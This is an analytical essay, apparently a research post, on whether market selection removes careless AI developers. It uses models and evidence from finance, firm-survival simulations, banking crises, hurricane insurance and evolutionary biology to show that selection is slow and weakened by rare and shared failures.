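In incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose all their wealth. Blume and Easley describe a case in which overly optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset. Accurate traders see that it is a poor investment, so they sensibly save less and spend more now, while the optimists keep saving and eventually own everything. In complete markets, the accurate traders could have bet against the optimists. But accurate traders do not always lose out in incomplete markets. Sandroni points out that those with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their wealth equally, have an advantage even there.

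The markets that bear on AI safety are far from complete. Someone who thinks a developer is underestimating a danger can decline to invest in that developer, but usually cannot buy a contract that pays out if a particular model causes a particular kind of harm. A contract covering the worst harms would be worthless because nobody could collect on it.

Even complete markets can waste information. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that selection favours the single most accurate trader, which removes the accuracy gained by averaging opposite errors. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 16%, and two equally rich groups put it at 10% and 20%. Their average of 15% is nearly right. But the 20% group is closer to the truth than the 10% group, so it gradually takes all the wealth, and the market's estimate rises to 20%.

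### Firms that would have done well later

Firms also improve with practice, so one that will be excellent in five years may look poor today. In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) used a simulation to estimate how often selection removes such firms.

Levinthal and Posen ran their simulation 100 times. Each run starts with 200 firms and lasts 100 periods. In each period, the further a firm is behind the current leader, the more likely it is to close. Each firm makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, ten in one part of the business, such as research, and ten in another, such as marketing, which allows about a million combinations. The payoff from each decision depends on five others in the same part and two in the other part, so a change that improves one payoff can reduce others. Firms look for improvements by changing one decision at a time.

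They compared four kinds of firm. One kind puts a change into practice to find out whether it works. The other three check changes beforehand. Of these, one treats the business as a single problem, one has two departments working in parallel, and one has two departments but the second starts only in period 30. Without selection, all four kinds reach about the same average performance in the end.

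Strong selection closes about 95% of firms. Between 65% and 77% of the survivors were mistakes, meaning they would not have been among the best performers in the final period if every firm had survived. The error rate was lowest among firms that checked changes across the whole business beforehand, and highest among firms that started one department late, because their early results were a poor guide to their later ones. Performance in period 15 correlated with final performance at 0.52 among firms that checked across the whole business, but at only 0.27 among firms with a late department.

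Strong selection had a higher error rate than weak selection, but it did no worse when each was compared with chance. Among firms that tried changes out in practice, the error rate was 39% when selection closed about half of them and 71% when it closed nearly all. Levinthal and Posen suggest that gentler selection may be better for society because its error rate is lower, but much of the difference is arithmetic. If chance alone picked 102 survivors out of 200 firms, 49% of them would fall outside the top 102, and if it picked only ten, 95% would fall outside the top ten.

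Judging firms on more information did not reliably reduce errors. When survival depended on the last 20 periods instead of only the current one, error rates rose by 4% to 9% for the three kinds of firm that checked changes beforehand, because the older results came from before those firms had improved. A single early cull in period 15, which Levinthal and Posen compare to venture capital, produced more errors than continuous selection.

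One of their results is encouraging about market selection. Firms that checked changes across the whole business competed with firms that tried them out in practice. Under strong selection, those that checked made up 63% of the survivors, even though neither method leads to better performance in the long run. Checking avoids temporary setbacks, which can close a firm. Testing an AI model before release should bring a similar advantage if a bad release drives customers away. However, the simulation leaves out new entrants and changes in the environment, and AI developers face both.

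Selection is more likely to eliminate practices that take time to pay off. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, recount an earlier simulation in which one technology paid a fixed amount while another started lower but eventually paid more. Firms with the second technology tended to fail before it became the more profitable one. A safety programme that costs money for years before it prevents an accident could disappear in the same way.

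### When luck lasts

Denrell and colleagues also found that selection can go wrong in a simulation where nothing improves, prices play no part and the better firms perform better on average. Each of the 50 firms has a performance equal to its skill, which is either 1 or 0, plus its luck, and both stay fixed for life. In each period the worst-performing 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. New firms, like the original ones, are equally likely to be skilled or unskilled.

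If luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of skilled firms rises steadily. Denrell and colleagues also tried a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common. The share of skilled firms started at half and rose at first, but later fell back towards half. A firm that had survived 100 periods was less likely to be skilled than one that had survived 20.

This happens because each round of closures raises the performance that a firm needs to survive. The following figures come from calculating, for each distribution, the chance that a firm above a given level is skilled:

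| Performance needed to survive | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

An unskilled firm needs luck above 10 to perform above 10, while a skilled firm needs luck above only 9. If luck follows a bell curve, luck above 9 is thousands of times more common than luck above 10, so almost every firm that performs above 10 is skilled. In the long-tailed distribution, luck above 9 is only about 11% more common, so skill makes hardly any difference.

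Denrell and colleagues found the opposite when every firm drew new luck in each period. The share of skilled firms then rose steadily, even with long-tailed luck. They also prove that, in a very large population without replacements, the share rises for any continuous distribution. With new luck each period, a firm has to pass 20 separate tests to survive 20 periods, and skill helps with each one, whereas a firm whose luck lasts in effect takes a single test with a pass mark that keeps rising.

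The share of skilled firms also declined when firms, instead of closing, grew or shrank by 10% a period according to how they performed against the average. It still declined when new firms had a 90% chance of copying a survivor, and when luck faded slowly instead of lasting forever, but it levelled off when luck faded faster. If skill varies as wildly as luck does, average skill keeps rising. The decline also requires a pass mark that keeps going up. If every firm above a fixed level survives, the share of skilled firms never falls, which may be an advantage of licensing rules that close firms for missing a set standard rather than for trailing their rivals.

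Parts of the AI industry may fit the pessimistic case. An early lead in users or a rich parent company can help a developer for years. Denrell and colleagues give the example of products that become more useful as more people use them, so early popularity, which is partly luck, can decide which firm dominates. A developer's size would then be weak evidence of good judgement. A safety record may be more informative if it comes from many separate chances to fail, like a robotaxi company's daily trips, than if it depends on one early choice that happened to turn out well.

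### How closely growth follows quality

In real industries, a firm's quality appears to be only weakly linked to its growth. Denrell and colleagues review research that attributes most of the variation in firms' sizes to random growth. They also cite Giulio Bottazzi and co-authors, who found only a weak association between productivity and growth. This fits the finding that shifts in market share contribute only marginally to productivity growth. Fontanelli adds that some unproductive firms export while some productive ones do not, although one would expect the most productive firms to be the ones that export.

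Firms also survive or close for reasons other than quality. An owner with poor job prospects may keep a weak firm open, while an owner with better job offers may close a stronger one. Some large firms are protected from competition for years.

Luck can have a lasting effect on a firm's size even if it is new each period. A firm's growth in one year poorly predicts its growth in the next, but growth accumulates, so a firm that has had one very lucky year may stay large long afterwards. Firms' growth rates roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme results than a bell curve but is not long-tailed in the sense relevant here. If lasting luck followed that distribution, the share of skilled firms would rise for a while and then level off. Denrell and colleagues suggest this may help explain the weak link between productivity and growth.

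Saint-Paul finds in *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* that stronger selection can also make an economy unstable. In this model, more successful types of firm multiply faster, and firms differ in how much labour they use relative to capital. Stronger selection brings the mix of firms closer to what suits current conditions, but current prices can be misleading. As firms of the favoured type multiply, they can distort prices further, so the economy swings back and forth instead of settling down.

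Saint-Paul also finds value in a diverse "ecology of firms", because the types that will do well under future conditions have to come from those that already exist. If selection is very strong, types that do badly now become scarce, and the economy takes longer to produce enough of them when conditions change. An AI developer whose safety methods would suit much more capable models might go out of business before those methods are needed.

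## How long does selection take when failures are rare?

Sandroni's theorem, which Blume and Easley extended, shows that accurate traders in a complete market eventually take all the wealth from equally patient rivals, but it puts no limit on how long this takes. For a danger that appears once a century, even a modest part of this transfer can take longer than a human lifetime.

### How fast a correct view pays

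Suppose the chance of a serious accident is *p* each year. An accurate group of traders knows this, while a complacent group believes the chance is *q*, which is lower. As in the earlier example, both groups have logarithmic utility, so they divide their money in proportion to their beliefs between a contract that pays $1 if there is an accident that year and one that pays $1 if there isn't. If the accident contract costs *a*, the accurate group buys *p*/*a* of them per dollar of its wealth, and the complacent group buys *q*/*a*.

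The price is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare the two groups. An accident multiplies the accurate group's wealth, relative to the complacent group's, by *p*/*q*. A quiet year multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is slightly less than one. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, and weighting each by its probability gives the average growth of relative wealth per year:

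*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This rate is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the accurate group always wins eventually. The table gives the rate for several dangers and the time the accurate group needs to multiply its relative wealth by *e*, or about 2.7. If the groups started with equal wealth, that would raise the accurate group's share of the total from 50% to 73%.

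| True yearly chance | Complacent estimate | Average gain per year | Years to gain a factor of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 14.4% | 7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 3.6% | 28 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 71 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.19% | 514 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 713 |

For a given size of error, the time selection takes is roughly inversely proportional to how often accidents happen. Smaller errors also last much longer. Traders who estimate a 1% danger at 0.1% lose ground over decades, while those who estimate it at 0.5% can last for centuries.

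For the accurate group, these averages combine small losses in quiet years with a large gain in each accident year. If the true chance of an accident is 1% a year and the complacent group estimates it at 0.1%, the complacent group's wealth grows by about 0.9% relative to the accurate group's in every quiet year. There is a 61% chance of 50 quiet years in a row, after which the accurate group's share of wealth has fallen from 50% to 39%. Anyone who judged the two groups by their results at that point would pick the wrong one. A single accident then multiplies the accurate group's relative wealth by ten and raises its share to 86%.

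Selection is slow here because rare accidents provide little evidence, not because the market uses that evidence badly. Each group's share of the wealth changes exactly as a statistician's confidence in that group's estimate would under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. A statistician who knew only which years had accidents would therefore learn no faster. Learning faster requires evidence other than the accidents themselves.

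### When caution costs growth

In a quiet year, the accurate traders lose very little, only what they spent on extra accident contracts. Longer testing may cost an AI developer much more in lost sales and delayed releases.

Suppose carelessness lets a firm grow faster than a careful rival by *g* a year, compounded continuously. Each year there is a chance *p* of an accident that destroys a fraction *L* of the careless firm. The careful firm never has one, which is generous to caution. The logarithm of the careless firm's relative size rises by *g* each year and falls by ln(1/(1 − *L*)) in an accident, so on average it changes by *g* − *p* ln(1/(1 − *L*)) a year. Caution wins in the long run only if that is negative, which means

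*L* > 1 − exp(−*g*/*p*)

The ratio *g*/*p* is the average lead the careless firm builds up between accidents. If carelessness adds 5 percentage points of growth a year and accidents come once a century, the ratio is 5, and an accident has to destroy more than 99.3% of the careless firm's business to erase that lead. A firm that lost 90% of its business in every accident would still gain on its careful rival by an average of 2.7% a year.

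| Growth gained by carelessness | One accident per century | One per decade | One per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 points a year | 99.3% | 39% | 5% |
| 20 points a year | over 99.9999% | 86% | 18% |

The percentages show how much of the careless firm each accident must destroy for the cautious firm to outcompete it. Market selection has a reasonable chance of favoring caution in the right-hand column, where a loss of a few percent is often enough, and in much of the middle column. It has very little chance when accidents happen once a century, unless caution costs almost nothing.

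Bankruptcy always satisfies the condition, since a firm that has lost everything cannot grow back. But bankruptcy may come very late. If the two firms start with equal shares and carelessness adds 5 points of growth, the careful firm has 27% of the market after 20 years without an accident and 8% after 50. If the accident that bankrupts the careless firm comes then, that firm will be serving nearly everyone. New careless firms may also enter the market afterwards.

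### Banks that lost heavily twice

Banking had two severe crises close enough together to show whether losses in the first made the industry safer. Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, investors fled risky assets, and American banks' shares fell by an average of 26% within about ten weeks. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) compared 347 banks' losses in that crisis with their losses in 2007 and 2008.

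The banks that suffered most in 1998 also did worse in the crisis of 2007–08, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned from the first crisis. For each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower was also 5 percentage points more likely to fail in the later crisis, in which only 7.5% of the banks in the sample failed. Replacing the chief executive made no detectable difference.

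The 51 banks that did badly in both crises grew their assets 45% faster than other banks in the three years before 1998, and 70% faster in the three years before 2007. They borrowed more and relied more on short-term loans, which helps a bank expand in good times but leaves it exposed when lenders panic.

We can put rough numbers from the study into the formula above. A bank with a 1998 return one standard deviation lower grew its assets 1.9 percentage points a year faster from 2004 to 2006. If that advantage had lasted for all nine years between the crises, it would have made the bank about 19% larger, and the next crisis would have had to shrink it by 16% relative to its rivals to cancel the gain. By the end of 2008, its shares had fallen by about 17% more. Assets and share prices are different things, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that selection against risky banks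 was weak even with a major crisis every nine years.

The sample contains only banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it omits any that the first crisis eliminated and is better evidence about learning than about selection. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also concede that banks may have learned something and bought assets that merely looked safer. Lehman Brothers' chief executive said in March 2008, six months before the firm went bankrupt, that "we learned a ton" in 1998. The risky banks' strategy may also not have been a mistake for their shareholders, because the expected profits in good years could have outweighed the expected losses in bad ones. If so, there was little reason to expect the market to eliminate it.

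### Insurers before Hurricane Andrew

Even insurers, whose business is pricing rare losses, can become insolvent when one occurs. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida on 24 August 1992, and that year home insurers there paid $10.10 in claims for every dollar of premium, according to *The 30th Anniversary of Hurricane Andrew* (2022). The losses exceeded the previous ten years of premiums combined. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that at least 11 insurers became insolvent, or 16 by one count.

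Charging too little looked like good management until the storm came. An insurance analyst told the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2012) about an executive who had been delighted with his agents because they were bringing in so much premium. His company then paid out more for the storm than it had made in the previous 20 years.

The error was avoidable. In 1987, Karen Clark had founded a company that used computer simulations to estimate losses from rare disasters. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, the company estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers thought this was impossible, but the final figure was about $15.5 billion. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) wrote that Andrew was not a freak event. Its winds were about as strong as those of Hurricane Hugo, which had hit South Carolina three years earlier, but it struck a far more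 populous area. Florida had had few hurricanes for about 20 years, and during that time an insurer that acted on Clark's view would have lost business.

Hurricane Andrew eliminated some of the insurers that had misjudged the risk, but more careful insurers did not take over their customers. National companies, which had written 94% of Florida's home insurance, cut back there. Some set up separate Florida subsidiaries, which they could let fail after a bad storm. Smaller companies took over much of the market, and a lack of storms from 2006 to 2016 hid how fragile they were. *When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) found that these newcomers insured the riskiest areas, held less capital and were less diversified than traditional insurers, and that 20% of them became insolvent. It attributes their growth to lax regulation. Fraud and lawsuits, as well as hurricanes, contributed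 to the failures of 2021 and 2022. Still, within thirty years of Andrew, firms that were unprepared for a storm had again prospered during a long quiet period.

The surviving insurers learned to estimate hurricane losses from simulations of more than 5,000 possible hurricanes instead of their own loss records, as *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited* (Walters and Morin, 1997) describes. The models use over a century of weather records to estimate how often storms of each kind occur, physics to calculate wind speeds, and engineering to estimate the damage to buildings. A single insurer's losses are too few to add much. An industry can use evidence from elsewhere in this way to get around the limit that Bayes's rule sets on learning from its own accidents. AI developers can do the same, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

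### Decades of selection, months of progress

AI is changing too fast to wait decades for market selection to work. After an eleven-week study, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

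METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

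An accurate view of a 10% danger takes seven years to gain its factor of 2.7. At twice the earlier pace, those seven years would contain as much progress as fourteen years did before. For a 1% danger, the wait is 71 years. Using a speedup of 1.4 instead of 1.9 would make no practical difference to the comparison.

Fast progress also makes old evidence less useful. The formulas assume that the danger stays the same, so a year without accidents is evidence about the next year. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can complete on METR's benchmark, measured by the time a human would need, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected the growth to slow. At the tenfold rate, a year without accidents is therefore only weak evidence about the next year's models, which could complete tasks ten times as long.

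The worst AI accidents seem unlikely for now. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, although they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the risk is low, a catastrophe that would expose a complacent developer is unlikely to happen soon, and until one does, the developer keeps whatever it gains from complacency.

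Rapid growth could make an accident happen sooner, since more use means more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident starts at 1% and triples every year along with use. An accident is then more likely than not within five years, compared with 69 years if the chance stays at 1%. That would speed up selection, but it would also mean more accidents.

The same growth raises the reward for skipping tests. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If skipping tests saved a developer in such a market a month each year, and its sales moved ahead by the same month, its size relative to its rivals would grow by about 14% a year. An accident once a decade would have to destroy 72% of its business to cancel that advantage. Skipping tests may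 save much less than a month, or bring in no extra sales, but the 5 points assumed earlier now look modest.

### Could small failures speed things up?

Defenders of markets can fairly reply that most AI failures happen far more often than once a century. Suppose a careless developer has four minor failures a year, such as deleted files or leaked data, and each drives away 2% of its business. It loses about 8% a year, which more than cancels a growth advantage of 5 percentage points. After 20 years the careful rival has 65% of the market instead of 27%, even if no serious accident happens.

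Frequent failures also expose bad forecasts quickly. Suppose traders could bet on how many minor failures a developer will have. If one group expected two a year and another correctly expected an average of four, the accurate group's wealth would grow by a factor of 2.7 relative to the other's in about 16 months.

Minor failures help the market select against rare disasters only if the same practices cause both, and the evidence from banks and insurers is mixed. The banks that lost the most in the 1998 crisis were the most likely to fail a decade later, so there was time to act on the warning, but many of them kept expanding. However, banks' returns over a similar period in 1997 did not predict how they fared in 2007 and 2008, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm months of 2005 and 2006. Only a crisis strained banks' funding enough to reveal the weakness.

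Hurricane Hugo cost insurers about $4 billion, and the industry based its worst case for Florida on that figure. Hurricane Andrew later cost about four times as much. An AI developer could similarly draw the wrong lesson from smaller failures by fixing the ones its customers complain about and taking the fall in complaints as evidence that its models are safe.

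## What happens to selection when firms fail together?

A careful firm gains on a careless one only if an accident hurts the careless one more. That is why, when one event halved all three equal firms, their average accident rate stayed at 2 per decade (their individual rates were 1, 1 and 4). Shared failures also affect which practices spread in the long run and can give firms a reason to become more alike.

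### When nobody gains ground

A shared event stops selection only when firms are alike in whatever determines the damage. If the careless firm loses half its business in the accident but each careful firm loses only a tenth, because its precautions limited the damage, the average accident rate falls to about 1.65. Selection is more reliable here than with separate accidents, because one in three of those would hit a careful firm instead. Hurricane Andrew hit many Florida insurers on the same day, so differences in their losses were probably due less to luck than if each had faced its own storm.

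Competition tends to make firms alike. A developer may copy a rival's training method because it works, or hire the rival's engineers, who bring their habits with them, as Uber's engineers did when they moved to Aurora. Several developers may buy their tests from the same supplier. Some copying is necessary for better practices to spread, but unnoticed flaws spread with them. If all three firms end up with an accident rate of 2, the average stays at 2 no matter which one has the accident.

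A shared shock can also favour firms for reasons unrelated to caution. If one of the two careful firms has little cash and closes, while the other two firms lose half their business, the average accident rate rises from 2 to 2.5.

Recessions hit many firms at once, and the evidence on how well they select the more productive ones is mixed. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, found that in earlier American downturns, business shifted between firms faster than in normal times and in ways that raised productivity more. In the Great Recession, these shifts slowed and raised productivity less. Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers (2013), in *Do Crises Catalyze Creative Destruction?*, found that the East Asian crisis closed relatively productive manufacturers in Indonesia, although the firms that entered during it were more productive and made up for some of the loss.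 Caballero, in *Creative Destruction and Development*, argues that crises tend to freeze restructuring, and links this to the tight financial conditions that follow them.

These studies are about productivity, so they are only a rough guide to safety. But frontier developers depend on outside money, so an accident that frightened investors away from all of them might favour whichever had the most cash.

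### Independent and shared risk in the long run

Biologists have worked out how shared risk affects selection over many generations. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) compares two types of animal that both average five offspring. One always leaves five, while the other leaves either one or nine, with equal probability.

If each risky animal faces its own coin toss, about half of a large population leaves one offspring and half leaves nine. The average is five, the same as for the steady type, so the two types grow equally fast. If a single toss decides for all the risky animals, as a harsh winter might, their numbers multiply by nine in a good generation and by one in a bad one. After one of each, there are nine times as many risky animals as before but 25 times as many steady ones, because growth multiplies across generations and the bad generation sets the risky type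 back more than the good one moves it ahead.

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) derived the general result that selection in a varying environment favours a type that is strictly less averse to independent risk than to risk correlated across all individuals.

*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) gives an extreme example. The sun shines in 80% of generations and rain falls in the rest. One action yields three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. If each individual had its own weather, always betting on sunshine would be best, with an average of 2.4 offspring. But if everyone has the same weather, the type that always bets on sunshine dies out the first time it rains. The type that grows fastest in the long run bets on sunshine only 80% of the time, so some of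 its members survive any weather.

This may take a while to show. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a similar world with a 75% chance of sunshine. After 13 generations, the type that always bet on sunshine had nearly 16 million members, about 500 times as many as the type that bet on it 75% of the time. Then it rained, and the leading type disappeared. By generation 25, the type that bet on sunshine 75% of the time had 174 million members.

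### How much more a shared disaster counts

Most disasters leave some survivors. In *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025) calculated how heavily selection penalizes such disasters compared with independent deaths. They consider the carriers of a gene, which here could be the firms that follow a certain practice. Carriers multiply at a rate *R* and die independently at a rate *M*. Disasters also occur at an average rate of λ a year, and each kills a fraction *p* of the carriers.

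Between disasters, the logarithm of the number of carriers rises by *R* − *M* a year. A disaster multiplies their number by 1 − *p*, so it changes the logarithm by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative. The average yearly growth is therefore

*R* − *M* + λ ln(1 − *p*)

Disasters kill carriers at an average rate of *D* = λ*p* a year. Replacing λ with *D*/*p* gives

*R* − *M* − *D* × [−ln(1 − *p*)/*p*]

The independent death rate *M* has a weight of 1, while the death rate from disasters has a weight of −ln(1 − *p*)/*p*, which McNamara and colleagues call the inflation factor.

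| Carriers killed by each disaster | Inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

For example, disasters that come every 20 years on average and kill 60% of carriers cause an average death rate of 3% a year. But they slow long-run growth as much as an independent death rate of 4.6% a year would.

The factor has no upper limit, but it rises slowly. Even if each disaster destroys 99% of the firms that follow a practice, selection penalizes the practice less than five times as heavily as it would if the same average number of firms failed separately. The penalty becomes infinite only if a disaster destroys every firm that follows the practice.

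Selection does act against shared risk, but usually only after several disasters. Suppose a disaster that strikes once every 20 years on average eliminates 60% of the firms using a risky practice, while a rival practice loses 3% of its firms independently each year. The rival gains about 1.6% a year on average relative to the risky practice, so it takes 63 years, or roughly three disasters, to multiply its relative size by 2.7. Until the first disaster, the rival falls behind by 3% a year. There is a 37% chance of no disaster in 20 years, in which case the risky practice ends up 1.8 times as large relative to its rival as when it started.

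Selection also requires some firms to follow the safer practice. If every firm follows the riskier one, each disaster shrinks them all and there is no safer group to take their place.

McNamara and colleagues then let carriers of a gene choose between independent and shared risk. Drivers die independently, but a plane crash kills everyone who flew that day. If flying is five times safer than driving, the gene that spreads makes its carriers fly 80% of the time. Any one carrier would be safer always flying, but if they all did, the first crash would kill them all. By the same logic, an industry might do better in the long run if a fifth of its firms avoided the safest known method, even though no single firm would want to.

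The extra penalty may apply only to sudden losses. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) models a population in which births and deaths happen continuously. In the model, environmental changes that alter everyone's birth and death rates count no more than independent risk, but disasters that cut the population instantly count for more. If the same holds for firms, an industry-wide accident that drives customers away gradually would carry no extra penalty.

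### Where firms differ from genes

Firms change their practices far more often than genes change. Levinthal and Posen showed that this makes firms' current results a worse guide to their later ones. It can also make correction much faster than any calculation about genes suggests, since every surviving firm could abandon a dangerous practice after one disaster. But firms that were never exposed to the danger may adopt the practice in years without a disaster, when it looks more profitable, and then no safer group remains when a disaster comes.

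There are also far fewer firms than animals, and Okasha notes that the argument that independent risks average out fails in small populations. If five firms each have an independent 50% chance of failing, there is about a 3% chance that all of them fail. So even independent risks may not average out among a handful of frontier developers.

The inflation factor covers only the failure of the carriers themselves. An AI accident that killed many people but left its developer solvent would hardly affect the developer's growth, even if many other companies had the same accident.

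Perhaps the most important difference is that firms compete for customers. In McNamara and colleagues' model, the deaths of others in a disaster don't make the survivors grow faster. In business, a firm that fails alone loses customers to its rivals, but one that fails when they do may keep many of its customers because they have nowhere better to go. A chief executive may therefore have reason to be less averse to shared risk than to independent risk, whereas evolution should make animals more averse to it.

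### Why firms might choose to fail together

Banks may even have a reason to seek shared risk. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and independently otherwise. If each bank has a 10% chance of failing, lending to the same industry raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%, without making either bank more likely to fail.

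If one bank fails, the other can buy its assets cheaply, but if both fail, only outsiders are left to buy them. Outsiders would run the banks less well, so the government may prefer a rescue. A bank that chooses the same industry as its rival trades a 9% chance of being the sole survivor for an extra 9% chance that both fail. Its owners gain from this if a rescue is worth more to them than the bargain purchase. If the rescue were worth $30 million and the purchase $20 million, each bank would gain $0.9 million on average by choosing the same industry.

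The banks would choose different industries if they believed a government promise never to rescue a bank, but they won't believe it if they expect a rescue to be cheaper once both have failed. The government could also make rescues less attractive by taking a large share of each bank it rescues, but owners left with too small a stake have too little reason to run the bank well.

When the banks differ in size, the small one wants to imitate the big one, because it could not afford to buy the big bank and has a better chance of a rescue if both fail. The big bank would rather be different, because it can buy the small one and may get a rescue whether or not the small one fails. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research showing that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. In 21 emerging markets, governments were slower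 to close a failing bank when other banks were also weak. But Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that no direct evidence connects such delays to banks' imitation of each other.

AI developers might hope for leniency more than a rescue. A regulator can suspend one company's permit, as California did with Cruise, more easily than it can shut down a whole industry that other businesses rely on. Investors may be lenient too. Acharya and Yorulmazer describe a model by the economist Raghuram Rajan in which the market is more forgiving of a bank's bad results when the whole sector has been hit.

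The model also supports a good argument for markets. Without rescues, the banks choose to be different from each other, because a sole survivor profits from its rival's failure. That reward could be very large for an AI developer whose rivals' customers all needed a new supplier. *The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)*, from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, adds that regulation can make firms alike. If every institution has to manage risk in the same way, a shock is more likely to hit many of them at once. A government that imposed one safety method on every AI developer would run a similar risk.

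Still, firms can have reasons to imitate each other even if no government will help them. In another model by Acharya and Yorulmazer, one bank's failure makes lenders more wary of the surviving bank and raises that bank's borrowing costs. Banks therefore imitate each other to make it more likely that they all survive, even though this also makes it more likely that they all fail. An accident at one AI developer could similarly make investors less willing to fund the others.

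Firms can also become too similar just by reducing their own risks. Beale, Rand and colleagues studied this in banks that diversify their investments (*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, 2011). Suppose there are two assets whose losses are independent. In any year, each has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 7% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 3% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses 30% or more.

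| | Each bank holds a different asset | Each bank holds half of each asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 6.4% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 6.4% |

Diversification makes each bank safer by letting it survive a moderate loss on one asset. But a severe loss on either asset causes both banks to fail, so diversifying makes them more than six times as likely to fail together. Beale and colleagues point out that economic disruption tends to rise disproportionately with the number of banks that fail, and suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify differently from each other. Even rare extreme losses can make diversification harmful. In a network model by Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, this happens when only about 2% of shocks come from a distribution in which very large ones are relatively common.

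AI developers would face the same trade-off if each used several safeguards but all chose the same ones. One safeguard would often catch what another missed, so each developer would have fewer accidents. But any fault that got past every safeguard at one company could do the same at all of them.

### How many independent firms are there?

Five similar AI developers provide less evidence about what works than five independent ones would. The effective number of independent firms is the number of fully independent firms that would give as much separate evidence as the correlated firms that exist. With *n* firms and an average correlation of *r* between pairs of them,

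effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from how much the average of the firms' results would vary by chance. If each result has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent results has variance *v*/*m*. The average of *n* results with average correlation *r* has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is larger because chance variations cancel out less. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. Five firms with an average correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent firms.

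| Number of firms | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Adding firms helps very little if they are all alike. The effective number of firms cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a thousand firms count as fewer than 1.7. Going from five firms to ten adds less than 0.1 to the effective number, while keeping five and halving the correlation to 0.3 adds 0.8. If the aim is to find out which safety methods work, a few developers with different methods may be better than many with the same one.

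The formula assumes that each firm's results vary by the same amount and that each firm counts equally in the average. It measures only how much evidence that average provides, so it does not determine how often all the firms fail at once. Suppose five firms each have a 10% chance of failing in a year, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. One way to get that correlation is for a common event to decide whether all five fail or all survive in 60% of years, while in the other 40% each fails or survives independently. All five then fail in 6% of years. The figure is 3.6% if the firms instead fail independently within each year, at a shared rate that varies between years according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain probabilities. For fully independent firms it would be 0.001%. But independence is more dangerous if any one firm's failure could cause a worldwide disaster,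 because it makes at least one failure more likely.

The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, and a correlation measured from AI models' everyday mistakes may not hold for rare disasters. The weakness of American banks showed up only in a crisis, and an effective number based on calm years could likewise be much too high.

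## Do AI systems from different companies fail in the same ways?

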